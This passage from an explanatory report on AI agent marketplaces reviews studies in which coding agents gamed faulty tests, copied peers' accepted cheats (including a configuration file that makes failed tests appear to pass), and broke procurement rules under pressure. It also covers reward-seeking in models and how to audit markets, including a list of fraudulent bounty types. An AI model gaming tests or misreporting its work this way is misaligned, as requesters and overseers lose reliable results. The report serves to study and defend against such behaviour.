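Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade changing the tests or writing code for particular test inputs. An agent that could not do the task as specified was supposed to stop and explain why. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test.

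Agents working alone cheated in 4 of 60 cases. In teams whose members could read one another's earlier submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when there was nothing to read yet. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Lone agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team agents without it.

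One of those groups also worked alone, while the other worked in teams. But the lone agents in the earlier experiment cheated in only 4 of 60 cases, so the sentence stating the acceptance rule probably accounts for most of the gap. This matters for markets because almost any bounty with an automatic check needs a similar sentence, such as "The first entry to pass the tests wins 80 credits."

### After another agent's cheat

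Vaid then varied what agents could see of a teammate's work. These results are for one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat labelled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
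| An unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

In the last row, the reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one cheated themselves. It is hard to tell how much seeing a rejected cheat contributed, because agents that knew the acceptance rule cheated about as often without seeing any cheat, and these agents may have known the rule too. In other experiments, most agents copied a cheat that an automatic check had marked as rejected.

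Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. The label may act as permission, and agents often cited it in their written reasoning. Or the cheat may supply a method, because it was the only passing code the agents could see. Both probably contribute. Removing the labels from an accepted record reduced copying only from 81 of 84 agents to 74, which suggests that the code itself accounted for much of the copying. But a note that the test was faulty cut copying from 86% to 44% in GPT-4.1, although the code was still there to copy. The same note had less effect on GPT-5.6 Luna, where copying fell from 95% to 81%.

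Seeing an accepted cheat also affected the next job. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, with no teammates' work in view, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated, compared with 32% of those that had been shown nothing. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the effect therefore disappeared when the conversation was not carried over, so an operator can avoid much of it by starting each job with a fresh agent.

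Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far one agent's cheating would spread. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Vaid could not assign cheating neighbours at random, so differences between the problems may explain part of that gap. In these networks, the cheating did not carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule, perhaps because no code in the networks had ever been labelled as accepted.

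Warnings greatly reduced cheating if they came before acceptance. When agents could see one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated. That number fell to 12 when one honest agent warned that the test was faulty and that the rules forbade gaming it, and to 2 when there were two warnings. In the networks, cheating was at 12% after three rounds with warnings, compared with 30% without them.

None of these agents earned credits, and a real prize could change the results in either direction. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so no honest program could earn an accepted label. In a market with sound tests, agents would see honest winners alongside any cheats.

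### Which models copy

About 80% of the agents in the study were GPT-5.6 Luna. The other OpenAI models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Seeing one raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Not all Claude models resist copying. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite order with older models. They trained small open models until the models learned to trick the testing software, then showed fresh agents the models' passing code from other tasks. One trick was a configuration file that made failed tests appear as passes. Claude Opus 4.7 used this kind of trick in 51% of its submissions after seeing three examples and in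 85% after seeing ten. GPT-5.5 did so less than 1% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 between 15% and 17%.

GPT-5.5 cheated more often when it could try again. On tasks where its first attempt failed and it received the error messages, it then cheated 14.5% of the time when it could see three examples and 24.9% when it could see ten. A single attempt can make an agent look more honest than it is, so a market that lets agents resubmit after a failure should test them with retries and error messages.

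The two studies used different model versions and different cheats. Vaid's agents also saw a cheat for the problem they were working on, while Hu and colleagues' agents had to adapt one from elsewhere. The ranking of models probably depends on such details and may change with each release.

### When copying grows and when it dies out

Hu and colleagues also worked out when a rare cheat becomes more common. Suppose each agent sees *k* passing submissions, drawn at random from the previous round. The share of cheats among passing submissions then changes each round by a factor of about:

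*R* = *k* × *θ*/*u*

Here *θ* is the chance that an agent cheats successfully when exactly one of the *k* submissions is a cheat, and *u* is the agent's chance of passing when none of them is a cheat. The formula assumes that cheats are still rare and that agents never cheat without seeing an example.

Cheats spread more easily on hard jobs because there are fewer honest winners to dilute them. If each agent sees five submissions and has a 10% chance of copying each cheat it sees, the result depends on how often agents can pass honestly. On an ordinary job that they pass honestly 80% of the time, *R* is 5 × 0.1/0.8, or about 0.6, and the cheat dies out. On a hard job that they pass honestly only 25% of the time, *R* is 2, so a cheat that makes up 1% of passing submissions grows to about 2% in the next round and 4% in the one after.

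Hu and colleagues found that when Gemini 3.1 Pro agents passed code along on hard tasks, one cheat kept spreading long after the agent that introduced it had left. Comments justifying the cheat also accumulated in the code and became more persuasive over time.

Models can also pass cheats to each other through written advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated on 13% of problems in a single attempt when a model that had learned to cheat wrote the plan, and on none when an ordinary model wrote it. EvoMap's Genes are similar written recipes, so checking only the code in Capsules could miss the source of a cheat.

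An agent that cheats may also win more work. Hu and colleagues showed models the past submissions and pass records of four coders and asked them to assign tasks to one. Several models chose the cheating coder more often than an honest coder running the same model. Buyers in a market that displays pass rates could easily do the same.

### Does rewarding a pass change the agent itself?

A payment rule affects agents' behaviour through the text they read and through operators' choices of which agents to keep running. The credits themselves go to the operator, and the model changes only if someone later trains it on the results. In Vaid's experiments, the models stayed the same.

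Developers train models on automatic grades, and there is evidence that this makes some models reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A reward-seeking model adjusts its behaviour to whatever it believes the grader rewards, so it may behave well while it believes the grader rewards honesty. A model can also reward hack without any belief about a grader, for example by always skipping difficult tests out of habit.

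To measure reward-seeking, they trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, graders reward a certain coding style and the developer prefers the opposite. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The measure is:

grader gap = use of the style when the grader prefers it − use of the style when the developer prefers it

If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. Højmark and colleagues measured this gap in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. It tended to grow as training went on. In another test, the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. What the model thought the grader rewarded affected the late version's honesty much more than the early version's. The results don't show how the released model behaves,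 but they suggest that a reward-seeking agent could pass an honesty test and still cheat in a market that it believes pays for passing.

Models that learn to exploit their training tasks can also behave worse in unrelated tests, an earlier finding that *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced. In that study, training on tasks that were harder to exploit reduced the effect, as did telling the model during training that exploiting the task was acceptable (inoculation prompting). Another replication, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), had more mixed results, with rates of bad behaviour that varied between runs.

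The problem also occurs outside code. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that models trained with weak graders on medical and scientific questions made large gains that stronger graders did not confirm. Training with stronger graders reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

A market's archive of "accepted" solutions is a risk because a developer that trained a new model on it would also be training the model on any accepted cheats. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, preliminary work by Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, found that even training on documents that describe a model's tendency to cheat, without giving examples, could make the model cheat more or less often.

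### Was it the agent or the operator?

In Vaid's experiments, the agents cheated even though their instructions forbade it. In a market, an operator might have told the agent to "pass the tests by any means", and the submitted code would look the same. The platform can refuse payment in either case, but its next step should depend on who was responsible. Clearer rules may help if the agent misjudged what the requester wanted, but only better checks or the loss of money will deter an operator who ordered the cheat.

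The effect of telling a model to look for exploits depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes two open models that were trained on examples of exploits and then tested on 13 new kinds. When asked to look for exploits, both found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS 20B still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen 3 32B did so in under 5%.

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) also studied orders from superiors, using twelve models as purchasing assistants under an environmental regulation. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When a manager gave permission to use any supplier, compliance fell to zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and fine. Urgency reduced compliance more. With a small fine and a pressing deadline, no model complied more than 9% of the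 time. Bounties have deadlines too, although a closing date puts less pressure on an agent than a colleague pleading for help.

The same study complicates the earlier advice about stakes, because details of a fine made one model comply less. Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed a plain requirement to use certified suppliers, but it complied only 34% of the time after the researchers added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, exactly what the cheaper supplier saved. An agent may treat a small fine as the price of breaking the rule. Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance, by contrast, rose from 8% to 92% when it was told that another company had paid a fine. A platform could therefore explain the size of the stake to operators, who need it to weigh the risk, and give agents a plain rule and a list of recent penalties.

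An operator can also end up with a cheating agent without asking for one. If it tries ten combinations of model and instructions and keeps the one that earns the most, without checking how each earned its rewards, it may be selecting for cheating.

### Wording the rule, publishing winners and withdrawing them

A bounty notice can describe the result the requester wants without presenting the visible tests as defining success. For the hanging program, it might say that the repair must work for any delay, that hidden tests will decide the winner, and that an agent should report a test it believes is wrong. Nobody has tested this exact wording in a paid market, but Vaid's results on the acceptance sentence and Phan and colleagues' results on reminders both suggest it would help with some models.

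Agents should also earn something for reporting a faulty test. If an 80-credit bounty has a faulty test, an agent that cheats and passes earns 68 credits after EvoMap's commission, while an agent that honestly reports the fault earns nothing. The platform could pay 20 credits from the requester's escrow for a report that a validator confirms. An operator who planted a faulty test and reported it from a second account would gain nothing, because the payment would come from their own escrow.

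Vaid recommends that a system label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and that honest warnings reach other agents before then. A market could wait to publish each winning entry until it has passed the tests and the warnings have reached other agents. This matters most in continuing contests, where everyone starts from the latest winning entry. The same delay would also suit promotion on EvoMap.

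A reviewer who checks an entry before publication should not see whether it passed the automatic tests. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, AI reviewers blocked most cheats, but most reviewers let more cheats through when they could see that an entry had passed. The reviewers also rejected some honest solutions, so entrants need a way to appeal.

Publishing more than one verified solution may offer some protection against cheats. When Hu and colleagues asked a model to combine four agents' submissions into one, cheats often survived if only the cheating agent had passed the check, but almost none survived if an honest submission had also passed.

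A public correction may not stop agents from copying a winner that cheated. In Vaid's audit experiment, the note also said the cheating agent had been penalised, yet 68% of agents still copied the code. This seems to conflict with Okamoto and colleagues' result on fines, but Vaid's agents could still see the code, and it was the only code that passed the test. A platform that withdraws a winner should therefore remove the code from search results and shared records, and keep a private copy as evidence for appeals. Vaid says researchers still need to test this kind of removal. Removing the code doesn't help with agents that have already read it, so the platform should also notify the operators whose agents fetched it and advise them to start those agents afresh.

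## Auditing a market that is already running

After a platform removes one winner for cheating, its operators still don't know how many other cheaters they have paid. An auditor can estimate that number from the market's records and find out which rule allowed the bad work to be accepted.

### Tracing the credits

The auditor starts by listing every kind of event that added credits to an account, with the total for each and the party, if any, that checked the work before the credits were added. A validator's report on a test that the seller wrote doesn't count as an independent check.

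By the earlier estimates for EvoMap, promotions, calls and sign-up gifts came to between 54 and 91 million credits. Resolved bounties came to 0.7 million, about 1% of the total, and were the only one of these sources in which anyone compared finished work with a task. These estimates exclude validators' pay.

The credits created, minus those removed, should also equal the rise in total balances, including escrow. A gap means credits are entering or leaving in a way the published schedule doesn't list.

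The auditor also has to find out what the labels in the records mean. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar found that 35 of the 37 RentAHuman bounties marked "completed" had no worker recorded. Requesters could close a bounty themselves, so the label didn't mean that anyone had earned the money. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that many requesters took free work from applicants and never hired them. But some requesters may have closed a bounty because they found nobody suitable, and the public records don't show which happened.

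### Re-checking a random sample

Next, the auditor draws paid jobs at random and re-checks each one with a test that its seller has never seen. Suppose 30 of 200 repairs fail. The estimated failure rate is 15%, with a 95% interval of roughly:

0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85/200) = 0.15 ± 0.05

The true rate is probably between 10% and 20%. If the market paid for 10,000 repairs, about 1,000 to 2,000 were broken. The width of this range depends almost entirely on the number of checks, so 200 checks are nearly as informative about a million jobs as about 10,000. Halving the width takes four times as many checks. Even if none of the 200 checks had found a failure, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%.

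The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for broken repairs that the re-check misses. If the re-check catches just 60% of broken repairs, a measured rate of 15% means a true rate of 25%.

This sample also measures the share of jobs that failed, which may differ from the share of credits wasted. To estimate wasted credits, the auditor can number every credit paid out and draw 200 of those numbers at random. An 800-credit job is then ten times as likely as an 80-credit job to be selected on each draw.

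The auditor must not choose the sample by score. Suppose half the jobs scored above 80 and 5% of those fail, while 25% of the rest fail. The true failure rate is 15%, but a sample of only high-scoring jobs would put it at about 5%, and a sample of only low-scoring jobs at about 25%. If sellers can forge the score, the high-scoring jobs may even fail more often. A sample from one end of the scale also can't show whether higher scores go with better work.

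### Testing whether the score predicts results

A random sample can show this. The auditor sorts the 200 jobs by the score each had when the platform paid for it, divides them into four groups of 50, and counts the failures. Two markets with 30 failures each could look like this:

| Score when paid | Failures, useful score | Failures, useless score |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 50 | 14 | 8 |
| Next 50 | 9 | 7 |
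| Next 50 | 5 | 8 |
| Highest 50 | 2 | 7 |

With the useful score, the failure rate drops from 28% in the lowest group to 4% in the highest. The 95% interval for that gap is about 10 to 38 points, so 200 jobs are enough to detect a strong relation but may be too few to detect a weak one.

Looking only at paid work can hide a relation that exists. Suppose a requester inspects every entry, and the platform rules out only those that do badly on both the score and the inspection. Four kinds of entry are equally common:

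| Score | Inspection | Share that work | Eligible for payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Good | 80% | Yes |
| High | Poor | 40% | Yes |
| Low | Good | 60% | Yes |
| Low | Poor | 20% | No |

Among all entries, 60% of those with a high score work, compared with 40% of those with a low score. Among eligible entries, 60% of both groups work, because a low-scoring entry could stay eligible only by doing well on inspection. If the platform picks winners at random from the eligible entries, an auditor who examined only winners would conclude that the score is useless and might abolish a helpful check. The auditor therefore also needs a random sample of rejected entries.

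### Comparing scores with the published formula

If the platform publishes its scoring formula, the auditor can recalculate the scores and compare them with the actual ones, as Ye and colleagues did when they refitted EvoMap's formula. The auditor also needs to check individual exceptions, because a few of them barely affect the overall fit. If 20 assets in 10,000 score 15 points above the formula and all belong to one operator, the auditor needs to know what raised them. Fitting each week's scores separately can also reveal an unannounced change of formula.

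If a factor varies too little in the records for the auditor to estimate its weight, as with EvoMap's votes, the auditor has to submit items that differ only in that factor.

### Submitting test items to a live platform

Ye and colleagues' experiment with false claims was a test of this kind. They added roughly 600 permanent, labelled items to EvoMap, but the text was harmless and they limited the load on the platform's servers.

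They call the experiments non-intrusive, but most of the items scored high enough for promotion, so other agents could have found them and spent credits on them. In their ethics statement, they argue that the data came from agents and contained no personal information, but they don't mention asking EvoMap for permission.

An auditor working for the platform can get written permission to use test items, keep their number small and give a list of them to someone outside the scoring team. The platform can block sales of the items, cancel any credits they earn and delete them afterwards. Buyers should see the test label, but a model judge should not, since it might grade a labelled item differently. Tests of whether the platform blocks harmful requests should run on a private copy with no real users.

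On RentAHuman, one of the two researchers applied for a bounty that asked people to follow an Instagram page, followed the page and sent a screenshot. The requester never accepted the application or paid. This case shows that a requester could get free work, but not how often that happened. The follow was real, so the test added to the kind of bought attention that the study classes as abuse.

### Stake, performance and pay on Bittensor

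Lui and Sun's 2025 study of Bittensor illustrates how easily an auditor can misread a market's records. They collected 6.66 million daily records for 121,567 wallets on 64 subnets, from March 2023 to 12 February 2025. For each subnet they calculated three correlations, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one:

| | Validators | Miners |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and reward | 0.80–0.95 | 0.50–0.80 |
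| Stake and performance | 0.45–0.65 | About 0 |
| Performance and reward | About 0.50 | 0.10–0.30 |

Lui and Sun conclude that stake drives rewards and that Bittensor pays too little for quality. For validators, this link is by design, because a larger stake gives them a larger claim on miners' earnings.

The figures for miners are harder to explain, because the reward formula in Lui and Sun's own appendix doesn't include a miner's stake:

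share of miner *j* = *R*ⱼ ÷ (sum of *R* for all miners), where *R*ⱼ = Σ *S*ᵢ × *W*ᵢⱼ

*S*ᵢ is the stake behind validator *i*, and *W*ᵢⱼ is the weight that validator gives the miner, after any cut.

Higher rewards may instead lead to higher stake. According to Taostats' *Running a Miner*, the network automatically stakes a miner's rewards to the miner's own key. A miner that earns 10 tokens a day and keeps them staked has 1,000 staked after 100 days, while one that earns 2 a day has 200. Stake and reward then rise together, even though stake did not increase either miner's rewards. The guide describes the system after February 2025, so this explanation depends on the earlier system having worked similarly. The link may be weaker in newer records, because Learn Bittensor's *Auto Staking for Miners* describes an option to stake earnings with a chosen validator instead.

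The measure of performance is a bigger problem. For validators, it is agreement with the other validators, and for miners, it is a number called trust. Bittensor's *Emissions* defines trust as the miner's ranking after the software cuts high weights, divided by its ranking before. If every validator gives one miner a weight of 0.30 and another 0.01, the software cuts neither weight, so both miners have a trust of 1, though the first earns 30 times as much. Trust could therefore be almost unrelated to reward even if validators judged every miner perfectly.

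Subnets also remove the miners with the lowest scores, which leaves less variation in the records and can weaken the correlation further.

The study has no independent measure of quality, so it doesn't show whether Bittensor underpays good miners or pays them fairly. An auditor could measure quality by sending miners tasks with known answers, then compare the results with their pay. To test the effect of stake, the auditor could check whether miners earn more after depositing tokens from outside.

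Lui and Sun also recalculated past rewards under three rules that gave trust more weight. The correlation between miners' performance and reward rose by at most 0.009 with a small bonus, 0.04 with a changed split, and 0.36 when trust replaced the existing ranking. Some rise was inevitable because the rules based more of the reward on trust. Under the third rule, the two miners in the example would earn the same amount.

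Lui and Sun's figures on concentration don't depend on trust. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. They propose capping the stake counted for each wallet at that of the 88th-percentile wallet, which would raise the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. But a large holder could avoid the cap by spreading its stake over many wallets. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, which develops its own decentralised AI platform.

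### What has changed on Bittensor since

The study's data end the day before a major redesign. Maymin (2026), in *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*, and Learn Bittensor's *Emission* date most of the later changes to how the network shares out TAO, its main token:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Each subnet gets its own token, and the token's price sets the subnet's share of new TAO |
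| November 2025 | The share depends on how much more TAO people stake in a subnet than they withdraw |
| December 2025 | The supply of new TAO halves |
| June 2026 | The share depends on price again, with a penalty for subnets that withhold miners' pay |
| Later in 2026 | A further rule cuts the shares of weaker subnets |

The halving cut the daily supply from 7,200 tokens to 3,600 (Fortune, 2025). A July 2026 copy of Bittensor's page on emissions does not include the newest rule. At the default settings, a subnet whose share is at the rule's midpoint keeps half its weight, and a subnet with half that share keeps a ninth of its weight. The network then rescales all the shares to add up to 1.

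Nobody can use current data to repeat Lui and Sun's analysis of miners, because the network no longer calculates miner trust. The meaning of stake has also changed, because a validator's voting weight now counts the subnet's own tokens in full and TAO at 18%.

Maymin, who co-owns a project on Bittensor, points out that under both the price rule and the inflow rule, subnets that attract more capital receive more new tokens. An audit of the whole network would therefore have to check whether investors, as well as validators, can tell which subnets do good work.

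Changes to a market with known dates help an auditor test an explanation. Maymin predicted that halving the number of new tokens issued would halve the extra return on small subnets' tokens, and that return fell from 1.17% to 0.51% a day. But the inflow rule had started only a month earlier, so the halving may not account for the whole drop.

### When a bounty pays for harm

A bounty for a hundred fake email accounts can pass every check described so far. The accounts work, the requester accepts them, and the escrow releases the full payment. The auditor therefore also has to judge whether anyone should have requested each sampled job.

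Mehta and Deshkumar did this for the 303 bounties visible on RentAHuman on 20 February 2026. About a third came through channels meant for software, though a person may have been behind some of those. The two researchers labelled every bounty separately, with a kappa of 0.86, and sorted harmful or suspicious ones into six categories:

| Category | Bounties | Median price per worker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
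| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Opening batches of email and phone accounts |
| Posing as someone else | 4 | $60 an hour | Attending job interviews under another person's profile |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Taking photographs that record their exact location |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account, with places for 500 people |
| Getting past login codes | 1 | $60 | Help with one-time passwords |
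| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through a paid referral link |

The abstract gives $25 as the median price of such abuse, but that is the median for all bounties on the site. Some of the labels are debatable. Seven of the 12 reconnaissance bounties involved phoning a public library, and another bounty that both researchers marked as a security concern was for delivering a cold drink in Barcelona. Such jobs may be innocent or may be part of a plan the worker can't see, so an auditor should read all of a requester's bounties together.

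Seven simple screening rules, such as searching for requests to open accounts or for many places at a low price, flagged 52 bounties. Mehta and Deshkumar had judged 51 of these to be security concerns, although their six categories contain only 35. They wrote the rules after labelling the same bounties, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. Requesters could also reword their bounties to avoid being flagged.

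A random sample of 200 jobs could easily miss rare but serious harm, so the auditor should also run a targeted search for it. The two sets of results should be kept separate, because a search aimed at suspicious jobs can't show how common such jobs are.

### Signs, likely causes and first remedies

| Sign | Likely causes | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Most new credits follow uploads or registrations | The schedule pays for activity | Delay part of the payment until an independent check |
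| Failures are equally common at every score | The score relies on sellers' claims or weak tests | Stop basing pay on the score |
| The highest scorers fail most often | Forged figures or leaked tests | Replace the tests and ignore self-reported figures |
| A few scores are far above the formula | An undocumented rule, or someone altering records | Hold the related payments and trace the changes |
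| Validators almost never disagree | Easy jobs, copying or skipped checks | Plant jobs with known answers |
| Rewards rise with stake | The design, or rewards that add to stake | Find out which came first before changing the formula |
| "Completed" jobs have no worker or payment | Requesters taking free work, or closing unused bounties | Ask applicants what happened |
| One requester buys many cheap sign-ups or follows | Fraud or manipulation | Have a person review the bounties before they open |

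### Changing the rules fairly

An operator who published 1,000 unused assets for 20 credits each followed the platform's rules. The platform should let that operator keep the credits, and it should pay less for future assets. An operator who made up a success streak lied to the platform, which can reclaim the credits if its terms at the time allowed that.

Announcing a lower price can cause a rush to publish before it takes effect. Suppose a platform pays 20 credits on promotion and wants to move to the split suggested earlier, with 2 on promotion and 18 after use. It could honour the old terms for everything uploaded before the announcement, then reduce the payment on promotion steadily from 20 credits to 2 over 30 days. To prevent a rush, it could limit these transitional terms to each existing account's usual number of uploads and start new accounts on the new terms.

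Bittensor has used several such transitions. In February 2025 it converted all existing stake to the new system. Learn Bittensor describes a plan for voting power to shift gradually from TAO to subnet tokens until the two are equal after about 100 days. The November 2025 change was due to take effect over 30 days, according to TAO Daily's *Major Emissions Update*. When Bittensor later let subnet owners choose how to divide rewards among themselves, miners and validators, subnets that changed nothing kept the old split.

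But Bittensor also replaced the inflow rule after about seven months, so subnet owners who had adapted to it had to adapt again. A platform can reduce the risk of such reversals by calculating a new score alongside the old one for a month before using it to set pay.

The auditor should then draw another random sample to see whether the change worked. If failures fall from 30 in 200 to 18 in 200, the improvement is 6 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 12 points, so the improvement could be luck. With 800 jobs in each sample, the interval for the same improvement would be about 3 to 9 points.
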